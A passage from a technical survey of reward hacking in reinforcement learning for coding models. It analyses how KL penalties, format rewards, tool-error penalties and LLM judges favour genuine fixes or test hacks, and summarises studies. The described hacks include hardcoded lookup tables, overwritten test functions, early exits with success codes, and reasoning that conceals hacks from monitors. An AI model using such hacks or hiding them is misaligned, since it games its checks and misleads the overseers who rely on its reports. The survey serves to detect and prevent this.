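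This differs from the earlier table, where writing only fixes had a smaller penalty than writing only lookup hacks, because in that calculation the model kept writing its fixes in all their original variety. Each text is extremely improbable, but together they make up 20% of the reference model's output. A collapsed model loses that advantage, and the loss is usually greater for longer texts because they can be written in more ways. A long string can still have a smaller penalty than a short one if its tokens are very predictable.

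Dymetman suggests reversing the divergence to measure how far the filtered model is from the trained one. Training then penalizes the model for giving too little probability to any passing solution that the reference model would have written. Earlier work on related divergences found that this preserves more diversity. But in the running example, training that succeeded perfectly would also preserve the 20% share of hacks.

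### Hacks already in the reference model

Many developers fine-tune a model on worked examples before RL, and that fine-tuned model often becomes the reference. *Countdown-Code* shows that a small number of bad examples in the fine-tuning data can change the results of the RL that follows. Its task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the solution file and the test file. A separate check of the arithmetic, which is not part of the reward, identifies the hacks.

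Only two of the eight models that went straight into RL learned to hack. The project then fine-tuned the others on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, all of which passed the tests. About 1.2% of these were hacks, which o4-mini sometimes wrote when it couldn't solve the puzzle. The fine-tuned models still almost never hacked at first, but during RL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached hacking rates of 80–90%, and both exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero after the same fine-tuning, so the examples alone weren't sufficient.

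In a second experiment, the project kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share of hacks. Small models began hacking later when 5% of the examples were hacks than when 10% or 20% were. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B, leveled off at a hacking rate of about 19% when trained with 5% hacks and roughly 45–52% with the higher shares.

The examples also influenced which hack a model learned. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always replaced the test with one that returned True. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack through RL alone, changed the puzzle's target number to match its expression's result.

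A rise from almost no hacks to 96% is much larger than the filtered model's average over all tasks would suggest. But the filtered model is different for each task. If the reference model solves a hard puzzle 0.1% of the time and hacks it 1.2% of the time, 92% of its passing solutions to that puzzle are hacks. Training on hard puzzles can then teach hacking that spreads to easier ones. The hacking also spread to other kinds of task. On HumanEval, a standard set of small programming problems, the hacked share for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 3% in the original model to 38% after fine-tuning and RL on the puzzles. Most of those hacks were hardcoded answers to visible tests.

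The project didn't isolate the effect of a KL penalty, but its results suggest that the choice of reference model matters. When the project removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data, hacking stayed near zero throughout the same RL run, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any condition. A KL penalty toward that cleaner model would pull the trained model away from hacks, while using the model fine-tuned on data with hacks as the reference would preserve some of them.

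Model families also differ in how readily they learn to hack. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the open-model research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable test. The group used RL to train Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in many configurations. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. Some of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts to solve the problem, with bugs that the weak tests had missed.

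EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that request, GPT-OSS 20B still used exploits in about 25% of cases, compared with under 5% for Qwen 3 32B. A KL penalty preserves this unprompted rate, which differed greatly between the two models even though they were about equally able to hack. This comparison used fine-tuning, not RL, so it doesn't show how much their hacking rates would differ after RL with the same penalty.

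### Comparisons with other regularizers

Ackermann and colleagues propose a different safeguard, gradient regularization, which penalizes the size of the gradient used to update the model. When this gradient is large, a small change to the model can change its reward considerably. They argue that reward hacks often occur where the reward is this sensitive, with a reward model or judge giving a high score to one odd way of writing an answer. Their method favors regions where the reward changes more gradually, without penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point.

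They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with two kinds of reward. One used rules to check the answer and its format. The other replaced the correctness rule with scores from a small language model, which the trained model could learn to fool. The table gives accuracy on new problems.

| Method | Rules, 0.5B | Rules, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
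| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With rules, the KL penalty did not help and lowered the smaller model's score by eight points. With the judge, it kept the larger model's accuracy from collapsing to 1.9%, far below the 37.5% it had before training. Gradient regularization did best in every column. Ackermann and colleagues used a fixed β of 0.05 without tuning it, so a better-chosen penalty might narrow the gap. The results for the larger model come from single runs.

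Ackermann and colleagues didn't test any coding tasks, and gradient regularization may work less well against coding hacks. An override hack passes the tests whatever the rest of the program does, so small changes to the rest of the program don't affect the reward. Gradient regularization could favor this kind of flat region. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method might favor flat but wrong solutions in general, although they didn't see this happen.

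Another alternative keeps the reference model but changes the measure of distance. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call a reward reasonable if it correlates with the true goal on the reference model's own behavior. They say reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a reward makes true performance worse than the reference model's. The running example fits this definition. Among the reference model's rollouts, the correlation between passing the tests and being a genuine fix is 0.87. If training moved all the probability onto hacks, the pass rate would reach 100%, but the rate of genuine fixes would fall from 20% to zero.

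They prove that optimizing the reward minus a suitable penalty guarantees an improvement in the true objective, with less penalty needed when the correlation is stronger. Their penalty uses the chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = sum of π(y)² ÷ π_ref(y) − 1

It applies to the whole distribution of situations a model encounters and actions it takes, while the usual KL penalty compares the two models' choices in each situation.

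The chi-squared penalty drops KL's logarithm, so it penalizes large departures from the reference model much more heavily. In the running example, the penalty is 4 for writing only fixes, 24 for only lookup hacks and 99 for only override hacks, compared with 1.61, 3.22 and 4.61 under KL. The filtered model still has the lowest penalty of any model that always passes, at 3, so fixes and hacks with exactly equal rewards keep their reference odds. The chi-squared penalty helps when a secondary term favors the hack. If only the lookup hack gets a bonus and β is small, the hack overtakes the fix at a bonus of about 19.5β, instead of 1.6β under KL. Using the same coefficient doesn't make the two penalties equally strong in other respects, but the chi-squared penalty does make rare hacks harder to promote.

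Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and in training a language model on human preferences. Their penalty achieved better true performance in all four settings and was generally less sensitive to the choice of coefficient. Neither they nor Ackermann and colleagues tested ties between fixes and hacks in code. A later section covers a proof that no regularization of this kind can guarantee fewer hacks.

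### Effects on the model's reasoning

The most direct work on KL penalties and coding hacks is *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers used open models to try to replicate an Anthropic study of models that learn to hack during RL. They told the models about vulnerabilities in a coding environment and explicitly asked them not to exploit these, but the models still learned to hack.

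In a small follow-up, Golechha and colleagues found that KL penalties can make the written reasoning less faithful, so that it no longer reflects what the model does next. A plausible explanation is that the reference model rarely writes out an open plan for a forbidden hack, so reasoning that contains one incurs a large penalty. The trained model can reduce the penalty by writing ordinary reasoning and then submitting the hack. Exempting the reasoning from the penalty did not always make it faithful, so the penalty on reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

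This effect concerns what is visible in the reasoning, not how many passing solutions are hacks. A developer who relies on reading the reasoning might see fewer signs of hacking and wrongly credit the KL penalty with preventing it. Checking the code to measure the share of passing solutions that are hacks avoids that mistake.

### Training without the penalty

Many developers now set β to zero. Ackermann and colleagues say that recent work with verifiable rewards has generally removed the penalty, citing the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. Qu and colleagues also train mainly without it. When developers keep the penalty, it can be very small. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses β = 0.001 during training. At that value, an advantage of 0.0016 is enough to put the lookup hack ahead.

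They also show that accuracy is a poor guide to distance from the reference model. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on mathematics with four methods. Accuracy on a standard test ranged only from 57.0% to 58.0%, but KL divergence from the reference model varied by more than a factor of two, from 0.069 to 0.151.

At β = 0, the reference model still matters as the starting point, but nothing pulls the model back toward it. The exact updates that Qu and colleagues analyze would keep tied solutions at their original odds even so. Ordinary gradient updates don't. In the simplest case, where a model has one adjustable score for each possible outcome, the pass/fail reward changes the odds at a rate proportional to

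(1 − pass rate) × (probability of the fix − probability of the hack)

so the more common solution gains on the rarer one. In the running example, the hacked share would fall from 20% to about 5% by the time the pass rate reached 90%. But that treats all genuine fixes as one outcome. If the fix's probability of 0.20 were divided equally among ten different programs, the lookup hack would be the most common single program that passes. Its share would then grow, and the hacked share would rise to about 24% at the same pass rate.

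A real model has no separate score for each program, and what it learns on one task affects the others. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies this by comparing a policy shared across prompts with one trained separately for each prompt. The separate policies always ended up hacking less than the model they started from. The shared policy's results depended on the setting. Under plain gradient descent, hacks made up from 5.1% to 100% of its accepted answers.

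A KL penalty pulled the shared policy back toward the filtered model, which did not always help. In one setting, training without the penalty reduced the hack fraction by about 10 percentage points. Raising β to 0.3 canceled that reduction and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Some of the drop in accuracy may reflect ordinary failures, since about 10% of answers in the running example are also wrong at a β of 0.3. According to the paper, the penalty helps only when the starting model's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix training would reach without it.

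Before choosing β, a developer can check whether a KL penalty would favor fixes or hacks. The developer can sample passing programs from the reference model and test them on held-out inputs to estimate the share that are hacks, which the penalty would preserve. A short run at β = 0 shows whether training without the penalty raises or lowers that share. The developer should compare the shares task by task, because a reference model that mostly writes fixes on easy tasks may pass the hardest ones only with hacks.

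## Rewards for format and orderly tool use

Format terms depend on the outward form of a rollout. Some check the text, for example whether the reasoning is inside designated tags and whether the response has exactly one code block that a program can extract. Others check that the code compiles, or that an agent's tool calls are valid and run without errors. Developers use these terms because a training system has to find the code before it can test it, and because orderly rollouts are easier for people to read.

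*DeepSeek-R1* describes an early example, a reward for putting reasoning inside tags. It had the same weight as the accuracy reward and made the reasoning easier for people to inspect. DeepSeek-AI later added a reward for the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language, because the model mixed languages. The language reward lowered performance slightly, but DeepSeek-AI kept it for readability.

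### When fixes and hacks both comply

In the running example, the model writes reasoning before the genuine fix and before either hack, so all three rollouts can have the right tags and a single code block. With a format bonus of 0.2, each earns 1.2. Subtracting the group mean removes the bonus, and the standard deviation stays the same, so the bonus favors neither the fix nor the hacks, whatever its weight.

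A compile reward also rarely favors genuine fixes over test hacks, since passing programs normally compile. The exception is an override hack that reports success for a program that doesn't run, which a separate compile check could catch.

A format reward matters when some passing rollouts follow the format and others don't. Suppose eight rollouts all pass, but one of them, a genuine fix, is missing a closing tag. Under GRPO, that fix gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven rollouts get +0.38 each, however small the format reward is. If fixes and hacks break the format equally often, this adds noise without favoring either. A graded reward, such as the share of words in the right language, rarely gives two rollouts the same score, so it adds noise to almost every group.

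Hacks may break the format more often than genuine fixes do if the model skips its reasoning, as the smallest model in Wang and colleagues' experiments did. Requiring reasoning tags would penalize this, but the protection is weak because one sentence between the tags would meet the requirement.

### The token limit as a hidden length penalty

Genuine fixes may break the format more often than hacks if they take longer, so a format reward can act as an implicit length penalty. A coding agent may repair the project but reach a limit on tokens or turns before it ends the rollout properly. In *SWE-World* and *FrogNano*, such a rollout gets half the usual reward even though the tests pass. If this happens to 10% of passing fixes and to no hacks, the fixes earn 0.95 on average and the hacks earn 1.

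When the model writes its program at the end of a single response, a cutoff removes the program itself. The rollout fails the tests, and the format term penalizes it again. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, used a reward with this effect. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models to improve programs over several attempts, with at most 6,144 tokens per response. The reward has three parts:

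correctness = 1 if all tests pass, 0.2 if at least half pass, 0 if fewer pass, and −0.1 if none pass

improvement = 0.1 × (pass rate − best earlier pass rate)

format = 0.1 × (0.8 × length score + 0.2 × keyword score) if the format is valid, and −0.9 otherwise

Chen and colleagues add the three parts and clip the total to between −1 and 1. A valid response has a single reasoning tag, one complete code block after the reasoning, and no string of 32 or more characters that occurs eight or more times. The length score rewards longer reasoning, and the keyword score rewards words from a list published with *DeepSeek-R1*.

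The length bonus affects only programs that fail some tests. A program that passes every test already earns 1 for correctness, and its improvement score can't be negative, so the clip sets the reward for every valid passing response to exactly 1. In the running example, the genuine fix has 1,500 tokens of reasoning and the lookup hack has 400, but they earn the same reward if both are valid and pass every test.

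The −0.9 penalty does affect passing programs. If the training system can still extract the code, a malformed response that passes every test earns between 0.1 and 0.2, so a well-formatted hack scores at least 0.8 more than a malformed genuine fix. The rule against repetition could favor genuine fixes by penalizing a lookup hack that repeats a long line of code for each test, but a compact table of answers would avoid that penalty.

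A response earns −1 if the token limit cuts it off before the program. Suppose a genuine fix runs out of tokens 10% of the time and otherwise passes, while a hack always finishes and passes. Leaving out the improvement score, the fix has an expected reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.80, and the hack has 1. Without the format term, the fix would have 0.89, so the term nearly doubles the hack's lead, from 0.11 to 0.20.

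These effects follow from the formula, but Chen and colleagues did not train a version without the format term. After training, they measured one kind of hacking by swapping the expected outputs of two visible tests and counting how often a model changed its program to satisfy a wrong one. The count rose from 61 to 196 for one model and from 229 to 855 for the other. When they added examples of wrong feedback to the training data, the counts were 119 and 85. Since changing the data lowered the counts, the format term can't be the whole cause of the rise. The counts also measure edits made in response to wrong tests, not the hacked share during training.

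### Penalties for tool errors

A penalty for failed tool calls discourages exploration. Suppose each command has a 5% chance of causing an error. An agent that reads the code, reproduces the bug and tests its repair might use 40 commands, while one that special-cases the tested input might use 10. The agent making the repair then has a 13% chance of finishing without an error, compared with 60% for the agent that special-cases the input. If both pass the tests, a penalty per error usually favors the hack.

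The effect of an error penalty also depends on what counts as an error. If a failing test run counts, an agent loses reward for the good practice of reproducing a bug before fixing it. But if the environment blocks changes to the test files and counts each blocked attempt as an error, the penalty discourages override hacks.

Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon*, penalized both tool errors and long responses while training agents with 2 and 4 billion parameters to resolve issues in software projects. (Muon is an optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the model's weights.) The agent makes one attempt at each issue, so there is no group to compare it with. The advantage instead starts from the difference between the pass/fail reward and a running estimate of success on that task. At each turn, they add

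adjustment = tool-error term + length term, clipped to between −0.25 and 0.25

The tool-error term is −0.5 when an invalid action or a designated error occurs. On every turn except the last, the length term falls as low as −0.5 when the response exceeds 2,048 tokens. Because of the clip, a turn with an error loses 0.25 whether or not the response is too long.

The adjustment applies to every token in that turn, before a final standardization across tokens. If the estimated success rate is 50%, a passing rollout starts with an advantage of +0.5, and a turn with an error drops to +0.25. If the estimate is 90%, the rollout starts with +0.1, and a turn with an error drops to −0.15. On tasks the agent has nearly mastered, training can therefore discourage turns with errors even in successful rollouts.

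This design would favor passing solutions with few failed commands and short turns, so it would often favor the hack in the example above. This effect is probably weaker than that of a penalty on the whole rollout, because if the agent decides to special-case the tests during a turn without errors, that turn gets no benefit from errors avoided later. The larger risk is that the agent learns to run fewer tests. Ruan and colleagues also penalize the whole rollout when a response contains certain messages about rejected commands. This penalty could favor fixes if attempts to tamper with the tests produce those messages. These effects are all inferred, because the study did not measure hacks.

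Their ablations removed the length penalty, the tool-error penalty, or both, and kept the pass/fail reward unchanged. They plot one selected run for each configuration and draw conclusions only about the full recipe, which had higher training success than the baselines with both models. But the full recipe also changed how they normalized advantages, clipped updates and estimated success on each task, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties. Training success is measured with the same tests as the reward, so hacks that pass those tests would count as successes.

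### Bonuses for failing rollouts

If a format bonus doesn't depend on passing the tests, the model can raise its reward even on tasks it can't solve. This is useful early in training, when the model has to learn the format before anything can pass. Later, the same bonus can reward the model for giving up on a task, as long as its output follows the format.

*QuarkMedSearch* (2026), a project that trained an agent to search for medical information, describes this problem. The model learned to collect the format reward by giving an answer before it ran out of context, even if the answer was wrong. The project then changed the reward to 1.0 for a correct answer in the right format, 0.8 for a correct answer in the wrong format, and 0 for any wrong answer. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, describes a run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When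 this happens, it advises checking the components of the reward and making them depend on correctness.

Chen and colleagues' bonus has no such condition. In a group where every program fails every test but has a valid format, only the length and keyword scores differ, so training reinforces longer reasoning that contains the listed words, whether or not it helps. Longer reasoning may eventually lead to a solution, but the bonus also encourages padding that could later accompany a hack.

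### Reasoning tags and what the reasoning reveals

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, measured hacking under a reward with a large format component, which they took from Golechha and colleagues:

reward = 4 × pass × complete block + format score

The first two factors are each 1 or 0, and "complete block" means the response contains a finished block of reasoning. The format score is the average of four checks: an opening tag, a closing tag, exactly one matched pair, and reasoning that comes before the code. With well-formatted reasoning, a passing program earns 5 and a failing one earns 1. A passing program with no reasoning block earns 0, so the reward for passing here depends on the format.

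The table compares the four designs, assuming that each part of the reward in *DeepSeek-R1* is worth 1. For Hu and colleagues' design, "malformed" means a response without tags, assuming that the training system can still find any passing program in it.

| Rollout | *DeepSeek-R1* | *QuarkMedSearch* | Chen and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, valid format | 2 | 1.0 | 1 | 5 |
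| Passes, malformed | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0 |
| Fails every test, valid format | 1 | 0 | −0.2 to 0 | 1 |
| Fails every test, malformed | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Under Hu and colleagues' formula, a fix and a hack both score 5 if each has one reasoning block in the right place. The formula would favor that fix over a hack with no reasoning, and that hack over a fix whose reasoning has no closing tag. This is also an inference, since they did not train without the format component.

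They did find that override hacks increased under this reward in all four models they trained, which had between 7 and 14 billion parameters. These hacks included ending the test process early with a success code and adding a file that makes failing tests appear to pass. In one setting, the prompt described the hacks, and the pass rate rose, but a stricter check that called the program directly found almost no working solutions. Prompts that forbade hacking delayed it but didn't prevent it. In the other setting, the models had learned about the hacks from synthetic documents before RL, and hacking again emerged in all four.

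The tasks were hard competition problems, so the alternative to a hack was usually a failed attempt rather than a genuine fix. The results therefore provide little evidence about cases where a fix and a hack earn the same main reward. They do show that requiring tidy reasoning doesn't stop a model from hacking.

The format reward also does not ensure that the reasoning reveals the hack, because its four checks give the same score to honest and misleading reasoning. Hu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 label confirmed hacks by comparing the reasoning with the submitted code. The labels seem fairly reliable, since a human reviewer agreed with 93% of a sample of 150. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's reasoning acknowledged the hack 98% of the time when the prompt asked it to hack, but 1% of the time when the prompt called hacking misaligned. In the setting with synthetic documents, the reasoning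 hid or disguised about 30% of hacks in the two Qwen models and nearly all of them in Llama and Gemma.

No published run appears to have varied a format term and measured how the hacked share changed. One could test this in Hu and colleagues' setup by training with the pass/fail reward alone, on easier tasks where both fixes and hacks occur. The experiment would also need held-out tests, because their stricter check reuses the training inputs and lookup hacks can pass it.

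### Format rules aimed at a particular hack

A format rule can reliably favor fixes when it forbids something the hack depends on. *Kevin* (2025) trained models to write fast programs for graphics processors, called kernels, to replace code from the PyTorch library. A smaller model often copied the PyTorch code or used error handling to fall back on it, which gives the right outputs without doing the task. The paper notes that when no real kernel works, the hacks may be the only rollouts with a positive reward, and normalizing the advantages then reinforces them disproportionately. In a group of 16 with pass/fail rewards, a single successful hack would get an advantage of +3.87.

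The problem persisted with a larger model. On tasks that required combining several operations in one kernel, the larger model combined the simple ones and left the compute-heavy ones in PyTorch. The project then gave zero reward to any response that used PyTorch's functional operators, so a hack that relies on them no longer scores as well as a genuine solution.

Hu and colleagues' system accepts extra files along with the solution, and one of the hacks in their study needs such a file. A similar rule that allowed only one code block and no extra files would block that hack. The hack that ends the test process early would still work, because it fits in a single block. Such a rule can also reject genuine fixes that need a second file.

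## Language models as judges of code quality

Calculating a length, KL or format term doesn't require understanding what the program does. For a judge term, a language model reads the solution and returns a verdict, which the developer turns into part of the reward. The judge could therefore detect that a passing program only returns four stored answers. Whether it does depends on what the developer asks it and what it is given to read. The model in training also learns what the judge scores highly, so a judge that worked well at the start can stop working.

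### What a judge reads and returns

Developers use four main designs.

- A quality score rates the code on a scale, for readability or for quality overall.
- A rubric breaks quality into criteria, and the judge decides whether the solution meets each one.
- A comparison shows the judge two solutions and asks which is better.
- A hack penalty lowers the reward if the judge thinks the rollout exploits the tests.

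Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compute a rubric reward as

reward = (weight of desired criteria met + weight of undesired criteria avoided) ÷ total weight

so it always lies between 0 and 1.

In coding, the Qwen Team uses rubric-based judges for web pages, where tests capture little of what a user wants. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) describes Posterior-GRPO, in which a reasoning model scores the trained model's reasoning, but only when the resulting code runs correctly. The survey recommends this kind of condition for preference scores in general. Among the 628 studies in Kadam's review, 13 use another language model during training to make code more readable or maintainable, and 16 use a static analyzer, a program that inspects code without running it. Some of these only filter the training data,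 so fewer use a judge as a reward.

The hacks a judge can catch depend on what it reads. For the Roman numeral task, the final code and the task statement are enough to expose the lookup hack, because a table with four entries can't convert every number. Without the task statement, the same table could be correct. A diff exposes an override hack only if it includes the test files. Seeing the tests also helps the judge match a suspicious special case to a tested input. The coding model's reasoning may contain an open plan to cheat, but it may also mislead the judge, as Hu and colleagues found.

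A developer can use the judge's verdict as a weighted bonus, a subtraction or a multiplier in the reward, or can discard the rollouts that the judge flags. A small weight gives little protection against a bad judge, because under GRPO the weight cancels out when every rollout in the group passes the tests.

### Good code and evaded tasks

A developer can ask a judge whether a program is good code or whether it evades the task. A lookup hack can do very well on the quality question. Here is the earlier one again, tidied up:

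```python
def to_roman(n: int) -> str:
    """Convert a whole number to a Roman numeral."""
    # A precomputed table keeps each lookup fast.
    numerals = {
        4: "IV",
        9: "IX",
        40: "XL",
        1994: "MCMXCIV",
    }
    return numerals[n]
```

The table compares it with the genuine fix from the first section, using an invented rubric.

| Criterion | Genuine fix | Tidy lookup hack |
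|---|---|---|
| Describes its purpose | no | yes |
| Declares its types | no | yes |
| Avoids nested loops | no | yes |
| Has consistent formatting | yes | yes |
| Works for every number the task allows | yes | no |

With equal weights, the fix scores 0.4 and the hack 0.8. If the last criterion has weight w and the others have weight 1, the fix scores higher only when

1 + w > 4, so w > 3

The weight w on the criterion for doing the task has to exceed the hack's total lead on the style criteria. This also assumes that the judge always notices that the hack fails to do the task. If it notices only half the time, w has to exceed 6.

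Training would change these scores, since the model can learn to document its fixes too. The fix would then lose only the point for nested loops, so any w above 1 would be enough. But the hack can keep that point however long training continues, because a table of answers is simpler than an algorithm.

Asking about evasion avoids the problem of weights, and the tidy comments shouldn't matter. Narrow patches are harder to catch. The Roman numeral program without its entries for 500 and 400 is still a test hack as defined here, but it looks like an ordinary attempt with a mistake, and a judge looking for cheating could reasonably let it pass. To catch it, the judge has to check whether the program is correct, which for real software is often about as hard as writing the fix.

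### A judge penalty when models can rewrite the tests

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested a hack penalty against an override hack, in which a model replaces the function that runs the tests. The models could do this, although the prompt never suggested it. Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini, with about 4 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard LeetCode problems. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing every test.

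Both models tried replacing the tests from the first step, but at first their own programs failed the new tests. After about 10 steps they mostly went back to solving the problems. The problems were too hard to bring much reward, and from about step 25 the models replaced the tests with print statements that can't fail. The same pattern appeared with five random seeds. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them legitimately, while Llama still returned to hacking. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct rollouts could count toward each update, hacking took over sooner in both models.

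For the judge penalty, Claude 4.5 Haiku read each rollout and answered a deliberately general question about whether the rollout seemed to exploit or hack the evaluator. The table gives the results in percent. Wu and Tang measured hack rates with the test function editable and pass rates with it locked, so a hack can't raise the pass rate.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: hacks | Phi-4-mini: LeetCode passes | Llama-3.2-3B: hacks | Llama-3.2-3B: LeetCode passes |
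|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Suppression while generating | 72.3 | 6.1 | 53.4 | 3.0 |
| Judge penalty | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
| Additive shortcut penalty | 64.8 | 4.2 | 47.8 | 3.0 |
| Multiplicative shortcut penalty | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| Test function closed in training | 2.5 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |

In both models, the judge penalty removed more than two-thirds of the hacks but recovered only about half of the pass rate lost to hacking. The remaining hacks still outnumber the real solutions. As a rough estimate, if the two rates in each row held under the same conditions, hacks would make up about 80% of Phi-4-mini's successes and 85% of Llama's after the penalty.

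With the test function closed, adding the judge penalty barely changed the pass rate (15.0% against 15.2% for Phi-4-mini, and 6.7% against 6.8% for Llama). So the judge's false alarms did little harm when there were no test hacks to catch.

The other interventions use a signal from inside the trained model. Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than coding. In each pair, one sentence expresses a wish to take a shortcut and the other a wish to do the job properly. They averaged the difference between the model's activations on the two sentences over 60 of the pairs to get a "shortcut direction". A rollout's shortcut score is how far its activations point in that direction. The score separated hacks from other rollouts with an AUC of 97 (100 is perfect and 50 is chance), while similar scores for verbosity, formality and code style reached only 51 to 57.

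The penalties use z, which is the shortcut score in standard deviations above the group's mean, and apply only when z is positive:

additive: new reward = reward − α × z

multiplicative: new reward = reward × (1 − α × σ(z))

Here σ is again the logistic function, which is at least 0.5 for positive z. Wu and Tang used α = 2 for both penalties. For a successful hack with a reward of 3.5 and z = 1, the additive penalty leaves a reward of 1.5. This is still well above the 0.5 that an unpenalized failing program gets for compiling, so training can still reinforce the hack. The multiplicative penalty reduces the reward to −1.6. At α = 1 it would leave 0.94, and in the experiment the hack rate for Phi-4-mini was 84.0% at α = 1 and 24.9% at α = 2. Wu and Tang attribute the multiplicative penalty's success to its focus on high-reward rollouts. They describe it as a discount, which seems too mild because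 at α = 2 it can make a positive reward negative.

With the test function closed, the multiplicative penalty barely changed either model's pass rate. Phi-4-mini's was 15.0% with the penalty and 15.2% without it, and Llama's was 6.8% either way. As written, the formula should have hurt genuine fixes too, because a fix that scores barely above its group's average loses its entire reward at α = 2.

Wu and Tang say the judge penalty did worse than the multiplicative one because it acts only at inference, leaving the model free to work around it. But their own description of the method lists the judge penalty among the interventions made during training. The table also conflicts with their explanation, because the additive penalty acts on the training signal, as the multiplicative one does, and did far worse than the judge. Simpler explanations are that the judge missed some hacks or that its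 penalty was too small. Wu and Tang tuned α for their own method on Phi-4-mini and describe no similar tuning for the judge.

The models in this experiment could rarely solve the problems, so the alternative to a hack was usually a failed attempt. The results show that a judge can make hacking earn less reward than failing, which is harder than separating a hack from a fix when both earn the same reward for passing the tests.

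### Detectors that make mistakes

Suppose a judge flags a share t of hacks and a share f of genuine fixes, and each flag costs P. Between a fix and a hack that both pass,

average lead of the fix = P × (t − f)

Even a poor judge therefore favors fixes on average, as long as it flags hacks more often than fixes. But a hack is worth less than a failure only if P × t exceeds the whole reward for passing. With Wu and Tang's rewards and a judge that catches 90% of hacks, a penalty of 3 leaves a hack with an average reward of 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8, compared with 0.5 for a program that only compiles. A penalty of 4 lowers the hack's average reward to −0.1.

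*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an ICLR 2026 paper, compares ways of using such detectors in two environments. In the first, Qwen3-4B can overwrite the tests for LeetCode problems. The second is a medical conversation in which part of the reward is for flattery. The best interventions matched the performance of models trained without a loophole and did not significantly increase hacking.

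According to an earlier online account of the coding experiments, the researchers ran each intervention three times. Without an intervention, the model hacked in about 79% of its answers after training. To intervene, the researchers either subtracted 3 from the reward of every flagged rollout, which cancels the reward for passing, or screened the rollout out of the update. With perfect labels, penalties reduced hacking to about zero and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Both also produced models that were slightly better at programming than models trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers.

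Imperfect detectors gave uneven results. When the researchers flipped 10% of the correct labels, penalized runs hacked 15% of the time on average, because one of the three began hacking heavily. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, was only 80% accurate during training, yet none of its penalized runs hacked. Accuracy alone is evidently a poor guide to how well a detector will work, and an average over only three runs is also unreliable.

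The language-model judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, with a prompt that described common exploits and told it to distrust comments in the code. Its accuracy fell from 67% on saved examples to about 50% during training, although it still caught roughly 85 to 95% of the hacks. Using the judge to apply a penalty gave real protection, but when it was used for screening, two of the three runs learned to hack. When a judge screens out most of a batch, the few hacks it misses make up much of what remains, and they usually have the highest rewards.

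Because the judge also flagged genuine fixes, models trained with it learned less about coding than models trained with the probe or with perfect labels. If a judge flags 90% of hacks and 50% of fixes, a penalty of 3 still makes the average reward 1.2 higher for fixes than for hacks, but half of the fixes lose all the reward they earned by passing.

*Countdown-Code* also applied a flat penalty to detected hacks. As the penalty increased, the hacking rate of its 7-billion-parameter model fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on a set of LeetCode problems. Training penalized hacks only in the arithmetic puzzles, so the reduction carried over to ordinary programming.

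Hacks subtler than replacing a test function are harder to detect. Deshpande and colleagues collected 517 long coding sessions, 249 of them free of hacks, which Claude Opus 4.5 had written and software engineers had checked. When models read one session at a time, the best macro F1, a score that averages performance on hacked and clean sessions, was 45%. When they read several sessions together, the best score rose to 63%, achieved by GPT-5.2. Models had the most trouble when spotting a hack required understanding what the code was for, but people handled those cases well. The models date from January 2026, and newer ones may do better.

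Reading sessions together resembles showing a judge a whole group of rollouts, and Deshpande and colleagues designed this approach with GRPO in mind. They found that detection improves when more of the sessions are clean. During training, a judge that depends on the contrast between clean and hacked sessions would therefore get worse as hacks spread through the group.

### Longer answers and surface polish

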